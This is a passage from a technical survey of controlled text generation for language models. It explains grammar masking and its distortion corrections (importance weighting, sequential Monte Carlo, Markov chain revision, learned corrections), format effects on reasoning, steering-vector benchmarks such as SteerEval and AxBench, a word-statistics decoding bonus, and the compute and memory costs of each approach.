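The simplest way to sample from the target is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards every invalid text. The accepted texts follow the target distribution exactly, and each takes $1/Z$ draws on average. In the example, that is 32/17, or about 1.9 draws. With real grammars, valid texts can be much rarer. Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for test scripts for the SQLite database. Only 2 of 500 scripts satisfied the grammar, or one valid script per 250 draws.

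Reranking generates several complete texts, scores them and keeps the best. The score can come from a check too slow to run for every possible token, such as executing a program. Generating the candidates with masking ensures that all of them are valid, but they still come from the distorted distribution, so half of them would be 00000 in the example.

Importance weights correct for this. Each finished text gets a weight equal to its base probability divided by its probability under masking:

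$$w(x) = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} = \prod_t L_t$$

The program then picks one text with a probability proportional to its weight. Suppose two of four candidates are 00000 and the other two start with 1. The weights are 1/16, 1/16, 1 and 1, so the program picks 00000 with the correct probability, (1/8)/(2 + 1/8) = 1/17. Masking already produces the values of $L_t$, so the weights take almost no extra computation. If a slow check gives a text a score $\phi(x)$, the program multiplies the text's weight by that score.

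This method wastes computation because the model finishes every text before the program uses any of the weights. In the example, half the computation goes into strings that the program will almost never pick. When the target and the masked distribution differ greatly, nearly all of it can be wasted, because the number of texts needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between them.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

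Sequential Monte Carlo applies the weights while the texts are still unfinished. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, start with $N$ empty texts, each with a weight of 1, and repeat three steps:

1. **Extend.** The model adds one token to each unfinished text, drawn from the masked distribution.
2. **Weight.** The program updates each text's weight with the probability that survived the mask and the change in the slow check's score: $w \leftarrow w \cdot L_t \cdot \phi(x_{\le t})/\phi(x_{<t})$.
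3. **Resample.** The program draws $N$ texts from the current set, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and gives them all the same weight.

Resampling usually duplicates promising texts and drops weak ones. The copies then diverge, because the model draws different tokens for each.

Suppose a program runs the binary example with a very large number of texts, half of which start with 0. At each later step, the weights of these texts fall by half because the mask removes half of their next-token probability. If the program resamples after every step, their share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, 1/5, 1/9 and finally 1/17. Resampling therefore shifts computation away from 00000 early. In practice, Loula and colleagues resample only when the weights are very uneven.

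They tested the method on four tasks, with ten texts at a time. Each task had a slow check:

- **Goals.** The model turned a description of a goal in a world of stackable blocks into a formal planning language. The check simulated a plan and tested whether the result met the goal written so far.
- **Molecules.** The model wrote new drug-like molecules in a chemical notation, and the check tested whether the unfinished molecule was chemically valid.
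- **Data science.** The model wrote Python programs, and the check ran the finished lines on a test case and looked for errors.
- **SQL.** The model wrote database queries, and the check tested whether each column belonged to the table named in the query.

The scores for molecules are ratings of drug-likeness from 0 to 1, and the scores for the other tasks are the share of correct answers. The model already wrote grammatical Python in the data science task, so that task had no grammar mask, and the methods that rely only on a grammar don't apply to it.

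| Method | Goals | Molecules | Data science | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Mask | 0.09 | 0.19 | – | 0.56 |
| Mask and importance weights | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | 0.60 |
| Mask, weights and resampling | 0.40 | 0.21 | – | 0.60 |
| Mask and slow check (reranking) | 0.29 | 0.39 | – | 0.58 |
| Mask, slow check and weights | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Mask, slow check, weights and resampling | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

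The full method did best on every task. For molecules, most of the improvement came from the slow check and from resampling with it. For goals, resampling helped greatly even without the check. Correcting the distortion with weights clearly helped only for molecules and SQL, and only modestly. Loula and colleagues conclude that masking may distort these tasks less than others, such as writing ordinary prose. A check like the one for data science also works only when the task comes with tests.

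Applying the checks early used computation more efficiently. On three of the tasks, sequential Monte Carlo with five texts did at least as well as importance weighting with 50.

The method also works for rules that a mask can't enforce. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* used it to make small models include a chosen construction in conversations with learners of English, such as "enjoy" followed by a verb ending in "-ing". There is nothing to mask in a sentence without "enjoy", because the word can still come later. A quick check penalises unfinished texts until a cue such as "enjoy" appears, and a parser examines the whole sentence at the end. With a detailed prompt, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used the requested construction 58% of the time when it wrote one text, and 98% when it wrote eight in parallel.

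### Revising a finished text

A Markov chain method starts with one complete text and revises it repeatedly. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method of this kind:

1. Masking produces a first valid text $x$.
2. The program picks a position in $x$, keeps everything before it and uses masking to write a new ending. The result is a candidate $y$.
3. The program replaces $x$ with $y$ with probability

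$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y)\,q(x \mid y)}{p(x)\,q(y \mid x)}\right\}$$

4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds.

Here $q(y \mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $y$ when the current text is $x$. The unknown constant $Z$ would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Every candidate is valid. With more rounds, the distribution of the current text gets closer to the target.

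In the simplest version, the program always rewrites the whole text, and the fraction becomes the ratio of the two importance weights, $w(y)/w(x)$. A move from 00000 to a string starting with 1 always succeeds, while a move in the other direction succeeds one time in 16. The probability of 00000 starts at 50% and falls to 27% after one round and 7% after five, compared with a target of 6%.

On the team's benchmark tasks, ten rounds of this version reduced the KL divergence by a factor of five compared with masking. The researchers also used the samples for fuzzing, which looks for bugs by running software on many automatically varied inputs. Within an hour, the fuzzer reached 28% of the branches in the program's code when it started from 100 SQLite scripts written with masking, and 34% when it started from scripts written with the best Markov chain version. That version wasn't the closest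 to the target distribution, so fidelity to the model isn't the only thing that makes a varied set of tests useful. All these results come from one language model.

Two methods from 2022, COLD and MuCoLa, also revised whole texts, but used gradients to do so. They represented a text as continuous vectors and combined fluency and the desired attributes into a single score. They moved all the vectors towards a better score, adding random noise so that repeated runs gave different texts, and converted the result back into words. The rules must have gradients for this to work, so a smooth approximation has to replace a strict grammar. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues consider such methods inefficient and better suited to soft attributes.

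### Learning which tokens lead to dead ends

A program can also improve the next-token probabilities themselves. Park and colleagues' method, adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures (ASAp), starts as ordinary masking and adjusts the probabilities after each text it samples. Suppose its first sample is 00000. The mask removed half the probability at each of the last four steps, so a string starting with 0 has only a 1/16 chance of being valid. ASAp uses this value for the next sample and gives a first digit of 0 the correct probability of 1/17.

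One sample is enough here because only one valid string starts with 0. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) points out that ASAp has to discover each kind of error separately, which makes it slow when there are many. On the SQLite task, 100 samples from ASAp were further from the target than samples from plain masking. *AdapTrack* (2025) instead goes back and changes earlier tokens, depending on how much probability the mask has removed.

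Özgü and colleagues' method, SHIM, learns the correction in advance. For each grammar, the language model writes 1,000 texts without a mask. The program replays them through the parser and records the parser's state, the lexer's state and the chosen token at every step. As in FUDGE, a small classifier learns to predict at each step whether the finished text will be valid, but it uses these records instead of the text. During generation, the program adds the logarithm of the prediction to the logits of the allowed tokens, and the mask still guarantees validity.

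The team tested SHIM with Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. The table shows the average KL divergence from the target and the average time per text.

| Method | KL divergence | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| SHIM, next token only | 0.129 | 2.45 |

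The two full versions reduced the divergence by a factor of four to five, and no version took more than 1.25 times as long as masking. Logistic regression was faster than masking, probably because it steered the model away from openings that force a long ending. The version that used only the next token did much worse than the other two, so most of the useful information was in the parser's and lexer's states.

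The comparison disadvantages ASAp because the team stopped it after 100 samples per grammar to save time. SHIM's results were also mixed on SQL, where the team tested only four queries. Logistic regression improved on masking for three of them, but the divergence rose from 0.25 to 0.38 for the only query that joined two tables. SHIM also needs a model that sometimes writes valid text without constraints. If only 0.4% of unconstrained texts were valid, as on the SQLite task, 1,000 of them would contain about four positive examples.

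### Do forced formats harm reasoning?

Sampling from the exact target preserves the model's relative probabilities among valid texts, but it doesn't help if the rules leave no room for reasoning before the answer. A model that has to begin with `{"answer": ` must give its answer before it can write out any reasoning.

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that format restrictions reduce reasoning ability, and that stricter ones generally do more harm. The order of the output fields is a simpler explanation for part of their evidence. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly in JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, because it always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A format with the reason first might have avoided much of the loss.

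Results for the newer GPT-4o mini also don't fit the claim about strictness. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over nine prompts.

| Task | Ordinary language | JSON requested | JSON mode | Enforced fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 94.6 | 87.2 | 87.0 | 91.7 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 82.9 | 81.5 | 76.4 | 81.8 |
| Joining last letters | 83.1 | 84.7 | 76.0 | 86.1 |

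The strictest setting, which enforced particular fields, did better than JSON mode on all three tasks and better than ordinary language on one. Tam and colleagues also found that JSON mode often helped with classification, where the model only has to choose from a list. Will Kurt disputed their conclusions in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that makes tools for structured output.

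Later studies separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, gave the same prompts to six open-weight models with and without masking. They tested JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX on maths, science and logic problems. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and masking lowered it by another 1.6. The drop from masking was this small even though masking changed many outputs, raising the share that were valid from 56% to 92%.

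Lee and colleagues found that 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free ones, typically by well over 100 tokens. Correct answers were most likely to become wrong when the format made a response much shorter or much longer. This suggests that asking for a format changes how much reasoning the model writes out, and correcting the mask would not undo that change.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the opposite pattern in three open-weight models. Asking for JSON changed accuracy only slightly and improved it in two of them. Masking then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest, because Lee and colleagues also found a fairly small effect of masking on Qwen3-8B and didn't test the Llama model. The loss in accuracy from masking appears to depend heavily on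 the model.

Ray's calendar test shows an even larger apparent loss in accuracy, but it is weak evidence against masking itself. The model got 91.5% of 200 entries right when a prompt asked for JSON and 48% when software enforced the same fields. All the prompted entries were already valid, so by the limit of $1 - Z$, masking should have changed almost nothing, provided the prompt, the sampling settings and the rule stayed the same. The software may have enforced a narrower rule than the validity check, for example by allowing only certain spacing, or the two runs may have differed in some other way. The result is a good reason to test a structured-output system as a whole.

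Letting the model reason before it has to follow the format avoids most of the loss. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format. Compared with writing the formatted answer directly, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and reduced it in 2. Turning on a reasoning mode instead improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) similarly separate reasoning from formatting, but in one pass, by starting the mask only after the model writes a trigger token.

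Newer commercial models may need less help. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost little or no accuracy on average when Lee and colleagues asked for a format without enforcing it, and all three did better on logic puzzles. Enforcement still caused trouble in one case, where GPT-5.4 nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points with an XML mask. The model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of solving the problem. With a JSON mask, its maths accuracy was slightly higher than in free text.

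## Control accuracy and fluency measured side by side

A parser cannot determine whether a text is cheerful or simply worded, so rankings of control methods on these attributes depend partly on how researchers score the texts. Most methods also have a strength setting, and turning it up usually improves control but makes the text less fluent, so a control score is of little use without a quality score.

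### How studies score control and quality

Most recent studies use a judge model, a language model that rates each output according to written instructions, so what a rating means depends on those instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte used a judge of coherence whose scale runs from 0, for text that isn't valid English, through 50, for rambling, to 100, for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question. The judge is supposed to ignore whether the answer is correct, so a fluent falsehood can score 100. But its instructions also describe a perfect answer as free of hallucinations, which fits poorly with an experiment where hallucination was one of the three target traits. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, warn that judges can be biased and sensitive to the wording of their instructions, and treat the scores as approximate.

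Perplexity can be computed without a judge, but it measures how predictable a text is, not how good it is. If a model gets stuck repeating one word and gives each repetition a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the loop is 1.1, close to the best possible value of 1. A single absurd word also barely raises perplexity. If 99 tokens have a probability of 1/4 and one has a probability of one in a million, perplexity is 4.5 instead of 4. The attribute itself can also change perplexity, since simple texts use common words and a rude or technical text may be hard to predict even when it is well written. In the Plug and Play experiments, people noticed a loss of fluency that perplexity did not show.

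The strength setting creates a separate problem, because a developer can make a method look good at control by picking a high strength, or good at fluency by picking a low one. Heyman and Vandeputte therefore compared methods at matched coherence. For each method, they searched strengths between 0 and 10, halving the range at every step, until average coherence was near a target. They then interpolated between the nearest results on either side. For example, if a trait score of 40 comes with a coherence of 92, and a score of 60 with a coherence of 88, the estimated trait score at a coherence of 90 is 50. The choice of target affected the results of their persona tests on Qwen, where the mean-difference vector fell far behind prompting at prompting's own coherence but caught up when its coherence was allowed to drop to 80.

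Other studies combine several ratings into one number, usually with the harmonic mean. For three ratings $a$, $b$ and $c$, this is

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{a} + \frac{1}{b} + \frac{1}{c}}$$

Ratings of 4, 4 and 1 have a harmonic mean of 2.0 but an ordinary mean of 3. If any rating is zero, the harmonic mean counts as zero. A method therefore can't score well if its text is broken or ignores the attribute.

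The overall score also depends on whether researchers take the harmonic mean of each response's ratings or average each rating across responses first. Suppose one response gets 2 on all three ratings and another gets 0 for the attribute and 2 for the rest. Their harmonic means are 2 and 0, which average to 1. Averaging each rating first gives 1, 2 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.5. Combining the ratings response by response is stricter because a response that leaves out the attribute scores 0.

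### From a general tone to a single word

SteerEval, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues released in March 2026, tests how precisely a method can control a text. It covers sentiment, personality and language features, each at three levels of detail. In the sentiment domain, the target might be enthusiasm at the broadest level, celebratory emphasis at the next, and the word "hooray" at the most detailed. In the personality domain, the three targets might be autonomy, talk of self-directed choices, and the word "self-authored". Each domain has eight attributes per level, which makes 72 in all, and each attribute has 70 training questions and 30 test questions. Every question has two answers, one with the attribute and one without, worded as similarly as possible.

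The team tested instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 mini rated each response from 0 to 4 on the attribute, instruction following and fluency. The team used separate validation questions to choose the strength of each steering vector. The table shows harmonic means for Gemma, averaged over the three domains.

| Method | Broad attribute | Manner of expression | Specific word | Overall |
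|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 | 1.98 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Prompt | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 | 3.10 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 | 3.12 |

At the broadest level, the vectors did as well overall as the prompt. The mean-difference vector expressed the attribute more strongly, averaging 3.02 for the attribute alone compared with 2.66 for the prompt, but weaker instruction following or fluency offset that advantage.

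At the most detailed level, the mean-difference vector was hardly better than no control. Increasing the strength didn't solve the problem, because the attribute score often stayed low even as the text deteriorated. The vector may contain too little information about the word. The two answers in a training pair at this level differ in little besides that word, so their average hidden states are nearly identical. RePS did much better, probably because it trains its vector on what the model writes.

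A prompt can simply ask for the word, but even a vector that encodes it has trouble making the model use it exactly once. In the simple case where the vector is added after the last layer, it raises the word's logit by a fixed amount at every step. Suppose "hooray" normally has a probability of 1 in 10,000 per token. Raising its logit by 4.6 multiplies its odds by 100, so it appears about once in a text of 100 tokens. Raising it by 6.9 multiplies the odds by 1,000, and the word appears about nine times.

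Results on Qwen and Llama were similar. On both models, prompting scored 2.90 overall, RePS about 2.2 and the mean-difference vector between 1.8 and 1.9. Adding examples to the prompt raised its score to 3.24 on Qwen and 3.35 on Llama, a larger gain than on Gemma. In tests with up to 16 examples, a few gave most of the benefit for the two broader levels, but for specific words, extra examples often helped little and sometimes made results worse. All of these tests used one attribute and one question at a time.

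### AxBench

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark from Wu and colleagues, covers many more attributes but doesn't sort them by level of detail. Its 500 concepts per test come from automatic descriptions of sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 models. Each method has to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary instructions. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 2 on the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean. For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. For the prompting method, another language model wrote one prompt from the concept's description, with no such tuning.

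Prompting was still clearly ahead in 2025, and that July *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025), by the benchmark's first author, described hidden-state methods as behind. Newer methods have since overtaken prompting. The scores below are for concepts used in training, with steering at layer 20, except that the replacement model changes all layers.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
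| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Replacement model, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The low score of sparse autoencoders may be due to poorly chosen and labelled features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used supervised data to help select and label the features, and their results came close to LoRA's.

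The replacement model is the method that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to reproduce a prompt's effect on hidden states. They also published the separate ratings, with their own run of the prompt as the baseline:

| Rating (0 to 2) | Prompt, 2B | Replacement, 2B | Prompt, 9B | Replacement, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.719 | 1.064 | 1.055 | 1.202 |
| Relevance | 1.760 | 1.427 | 1.858 | 1.743 |
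| Fluency | 1.072 | 1.042 | 1.132 | 1.096 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.720 | 0.871 | 1.054 | 1.120 |

On the 2B model, the concept rating rose by 0.35 and relevance to the user's request fell by 0.33. The ordinary mean of the three ratings is the same for both methods, at 1.18 on the 2B model and 1.35 on the 9B model. The replacement model's lead therefore depends on using the harmonic mean, which rises most when the weakest rating improves. That measure is reasonable if the concept has to appear, but a user who mainly wants an answer to the question would prefer the prompt.

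FLAS, from Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, has the highest scores in the table. It uses a small network $v$ that reads a written description $c$ of the concept and moves the hidden states in $N$ steps:

$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\!\left(h_k,\ \tfrac{kT}{N},\ c\right)$$

The total "time" $T$ acts as the steering strength. If $v$ always gave the same vector, the steps would add up to $Tv$, an ordinary steering vector. Since $v$ depends on the current states, the direction can change from step to step and from token to token. The researchers used three steps and $T = 2$ for every concept. With a single step, the score on the 2B model for concepts not in the training data fell from 1.015 to 0.837.

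Jin and colleagues trained the network on about 16,000 concepts, and it also beat prompting on new ones, scoring 1.015 to 0.762 on the 2B model and 1.113 to 1.091 on the 9B model. The lead on the 2B model is large, but the lead on the 9B model could be due to chance if the 9B score is about as uncertain as the 2B score, which has a 95% confidence interval of 0.968 to 1.060. GPT-4o mini wrote the benchmark's training responses and judged the outputs, which may favour methods that learn to imitate those responses. That advantage can't be enough on its own to beat prompting, because LoRA was trained on the same kind of data and still lost to it.

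### Side effects that the combined score misses

Steering can damage more than relevance and fluency. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and also measured knowledge, mathematics, bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They averaged eleven side effects into one number and compared it with how strongly each method expressed the concept. On both models, any hidden-state method that expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt written by a language model also caused more side effects.

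The next table shows how much each method changes the unsteered 2B model's scores, each on a 0 to 2 scale, on English instructions. Each method runs at the strength with the best harmonic mean.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Prompt from a fixed template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
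| Replacement model, all layers | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Mean-difference vector | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The replacement model expressed the concept most strongly but lost more than four times as much relevance as the better prompt. The mean-difference vector did worse than that prompt on all three measures. FLAS did worse here than in its developers' tests, perhaps because Yang and colleagues trained it on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. The two prompts' results also differ a lot, so a method can beat prompting in one study and lose to it in another because the prompts were written differently.

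The average of side effects weights all eleven equally, which won't suit every use. For example, a tool that only rewrites restaurant reviews doesn't need mathematical ability. Yang and colleagues also consider the hidden-state methods useful in practice because a developer can increase their strength to get more of the concept than the prompt produces.

With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods' outputs still expressed the concept about as strongly as in English, but 11 of the 13 methods lost more relevance and 9 lost more fluency.

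### A bonus for typical words

None of these benchmarks includes a decoding method. An and colleagues compared prompting with three decoding methods, including their own, SWAI, which raises the logits of tokens typical of the attribute. It uses a table of scores computed from labelled texts, with no classifier or second language model.

Let $c_r$ be the number of times token $v$ occurs in texts of the requested class $r$, and $c_{\neg r}$ the number of times it occurs in the other classes. $N_r$ and $N_{\neg r}$ are the total numbers of tokens in the two groups. The raw score compares the token's odds in each:

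$$s_r(v) = \log\frac{c_r + \alpha_v}{N_r + \alpha_0 - (c_r + \alpha_v)} - \log\frac{c_{\neg r} + \alpha_v}{N_{\neg r} + \alpha_0 - (c_{\neg r} + \alpha_v)}$$

The constant $\alpha_v$ is 1% of the token's total count, or 0.01 if the token never occurs, and $\alpha_0$ is the sum of these constants over the vocabulary. They prevent division by zero and extreme scores for rare tokens. The final score divides by an estimate of the statistical error:

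$$z_r(v) = \frac{s_r(v)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{c_r + \alpha_v} + \dfrac{1}{c_{\neg r} + \alpha_v}}}$$

Suppose the elementary texts have 10,000 tokens and the others 20,000. A word that occurs 90 times in the first group and 30 times in the second has a raw score of 1.76. A word that occurs three times in the first group and once in the second has almost the same raw score, 1.75. After the division, the common word scores 8.5 and the rare one 1.5, because a difference based on four occurrences could easily be a coincidence.

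At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most likely tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the 50 with the highest $z$. This multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5 before renormalization. Since the bonus goes only to tokens the model already ranks highly, it does less damage than a bonus for a fixed list of words. But the scores don't depend on context, and SWAI doesn't estimate how a token will affect the text that follows, as FUDGE and TRACE do.

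Some scores in the table also reflect incidental features of the source texts. "Thanks" and "please" rank high for politeness, but so do "map" and "maps", presumably because the Wikipedia editors who wrote the requests were discussing maps.

An and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite news articles at one of three reading levels and rewrite requests in a polite, neutral or impolite tone. GPT-4o classified each result by reading level or tone.

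| Method | Reading level | Perplexity | Politeness | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 37.1% | 12.0 | 56.7% | 18.6 |
| GeDi | 39.0% | 11.9 | 22.1% | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 35.1% | 13.1 | 68.8% | 15.6 |
| SWAI | 84.5% | 8.9 | 77.2% | 25.9 |

For politeness, SWAI was 8 points more accurate than DExperts but less fluent, with a perplexity 10 points higher.

Control clearly depends on the word scores. When the team shuffled them among the tokens, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 points. When they asked for elementary text but used the scores for advanced text, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 9.5%. A bonus of 1.5 worked best of the four values they tried on reading level, while a bonus of 1.0 gave 65% accuracy. A developer who doesn't tune the bonus may therefore get a weaker result.

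A second judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash, put SWAI's accuracy on reading level at 85.2%, close to the figure from GPT-4o. Three human annotators recognised the intended level less often: 78% of the time for elementary texts, 63% for intermediate and 73% for advanced. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 17 texts per level, so part of the gap could be chance, but agreement between two judge models doesn't guarantee agreement with people.

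### A weak baseline

Random guessing among three reading levels would be right a third of the time, and prompting, GeDi and DExperts all did little better. Prompting did badly because An and colleagues used models without instruction training, which tend to continue a request instead of carrying it out. It barely changed the models' use of vocabulary typical of each level. In another test, the model wrote toxic text only 0.5% of the time when prompted for it.

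*Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) provides a better test of prompting. It compared prompts with FUDGE, DExperts and other decoding methods on models of about 7 billion parameters, with and without instruction training. On both sentiment and avoiding toxicity, the best prompts for instruction-trained models beat all the decoding methods and came close to human writers. Instruction training greatly improved prompting but barely changed the decoding methods' success rates, so it can reverse the ranking of the two approaches.

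SWAI might still help with an instruction-trained model, perhaps in combination with a prompt, but An and colleagues didn't test this. Their results show that word statistics can control a model that can't follow a request, but not that prompting is the weaker method in general.

### Why the rankings differ

The mean-difference vector's score depends heavily on which attributes are tested. On Gemma 2 9B, the vector got 16% of the maximum score on AxBench, 75% on SteerEval's broad attributes and 2% on its specific words. The studies used different judges and questions, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that AxBench's automatic descriptions lean towards concepts tied to particular tokens, and Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why prompting did so well there. Simple steering vectors will therefore look much better in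 a study of broad tone than in a study of required words.

Scores also depend on model size. Moving from the 2B to the 9B Gemma model raised prompting's AxBench score by 0.34 and the mean-difference vector's by 0.14. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, so results from small models can understate how well prompting works. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in their summarisation tests.

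Zhu and Zhu's findings on brief steering suggest that a benchmark can also put hidden-state methods at a disadvantage if it steers every token, because this can make a vector look more damaging than it needs to be.

No study appears to have tested input, hidden-state and decoding methods on the same strong model. SteerEval, AxBench and the tests by Yang and colleagues leave out decoding methods, while An and colleagues leave out hidden-state methods. None of these studies uses a model with more than 9 billion parameters.

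*Air-Decoding* (2023) covered all three control points, with learned prefixes, Plug and Play, GeDi and DExperts among its baselines, but it tested them on GPT-2 Medium. Its decoding method reached 97% accuracy on topic with a perplexity of 31, compared with 94% and 104 for GeDi. In the 2024 comparison, which used newer models, the same method came last, with notably low fluency, and did worse on sentiment than ordinary greedy decoding. Results on GPT-2 are therefore a poor guide to how the three control points would compare today. Newer decoding methods might do better, but TRACE, for example, was compared on detoxification with other decoding methods and with training, so its results don't show whether it would beat a good prompt or a trained steering vector on the same model.

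## What each control point costs and what access it needs

Controlling generated text takes preparation, time per token, memory and engineering work, and a method that needs little of one can need a lot of another. Preparation is the work before the first request, such as collecting examples, training a guide model or compiling a grammar. Every request then takes time per token and memory. Serving many users at once adds engineering work, which papers rarely measure.

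### Operations per token

A model performs roughly one multiplication per weight to produce a token, or about 7 billion for a model with 7 billion weights. The table lists the computation that control adds, where $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the number of entries in a hidden state.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work per generated token | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of $m$ tokens | Writing and testing | $2mdL$ multiplications for attention | $m$ entries in the key-value cache |
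| Learned prefix of $m$ positions | Training by gradient descent | The same as for a prompt | The same as for a prompt |
| Fixed steering vector | Pairs of texts, search for a strength | $d$ additions | One vector |
| Probe at every layer | Labelled texts | About $2dL$ multiplications | One or two vectors per layer |
| Plug and Play | A small classifier | Up to 10 forward and backward passes | Intermediate values for the gradients |
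| Classifier on $k$ candidate tokens | Labelled texts | $k$ classifier calls | The classifier |
| GeDi or DExperts | Fine-tuning one or two small models | Two passes of a small model | The small models and their caches |
| Masking | Compiling a grammar | One parser step and a check of the vocabulary | The grammar's tables |
| $N$ parallel samples | A way to score texts | $N - 1$ extra passes | $N - 1$ extra caches |

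A typical model with 7 billion weights has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 entries. Applying a steering vector takes 4,096 additions per token. A probe at every layer takes about 260,000 multiplications, or 0.004% of the model's own computation. Methods that edit only the prompt's hidden states add essentially no computation for each new token, as *On representation steering* points out.

A classifier with 345 million weights that scores 200 candidates separately needs 69 billion multiplications per token, about ten times as many as the 7-billion-weight language model. Scoring candidates with a classifier is therefore practical only if the classifier is very small or there are very few candidates.

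### Measured times

Krause and colleagues timed three ways of generating 256 tokens with GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. The model took 0.060 seconds per token without control, 0.095 with GeDi and 3.116 with Plug and Play.

GeDi's guide has 345 million weights and runs twice per token, so it should add 46% to the arithmetic, but the measured time rose by 58%. The same guide would add only about 1% to the arithmetic of a model with 70 billion weights. The guide must use the main model's tokenizer, so a developer who switches to another model family may have to train a new one. Training took less than a day on one graphics card.

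Plug and Play took 52 times as long as ordinary generation. Its ten updates, each with a forward and a backward pass, require roughly 20 to 30 times the usual arithmetic. The rest of the slowdown probably comes from moving data and from software that wasn't designed for these updates.

Newer decoding methods can add very little time per token. TRACE adds about 10%, and SHIM took at most 1.25 times as long as plain masking. *Meta-Ctrl* (Yidou-Weng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended TRACE's kind of forecast to robot plans, in which a robot must open a dishwasher before putting a plate inside. With an 8-billion-weight Llama model handling one request at a time, generation took 20.6 milliseconds per token with control and 20.9 without.

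The per-token figure excludes set-up time. Building the automata, the small machines that track which actions are allowed, took about three seconds per task. A typical plan has around 43 tokens, which take 0.9 seconds to write, so the set-up takes more than three times as long as the writing. Set-up time would matter much less for a long text or for a rule that many requests share.

Memory was the larger obstacle, because one automaton that tracked both the format and the state of the room would have needed 107 terabytes. Yidou-Weng and colleagues reduced this to 1.6 gigabytes by using one automaton for the format and another for the actions. They also trained Markov models on hundreds of thousands of sampled plans, but this may not have been necessary. On one set of household tasks, the success rate was 90.7% with an untrained model that treated all actions as equally likely and 90.4% with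 the trained one.

Masking can save time when only one continuation is valid, because a program can write that text without running the model. After `{"stars": 4`, for example, the only valid continuation may be a closing brace. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (Asadulaev, 2026) tested this with a 2-billion-weight model on an Apple laptop. Six JSON tasks needed 343 model runs with masking alone and 226 when the program filled in text that had only one valid option. Total time fell from 3.34 to 1.89 seconds, partly because the new software also computed the mask on the graphics processor.

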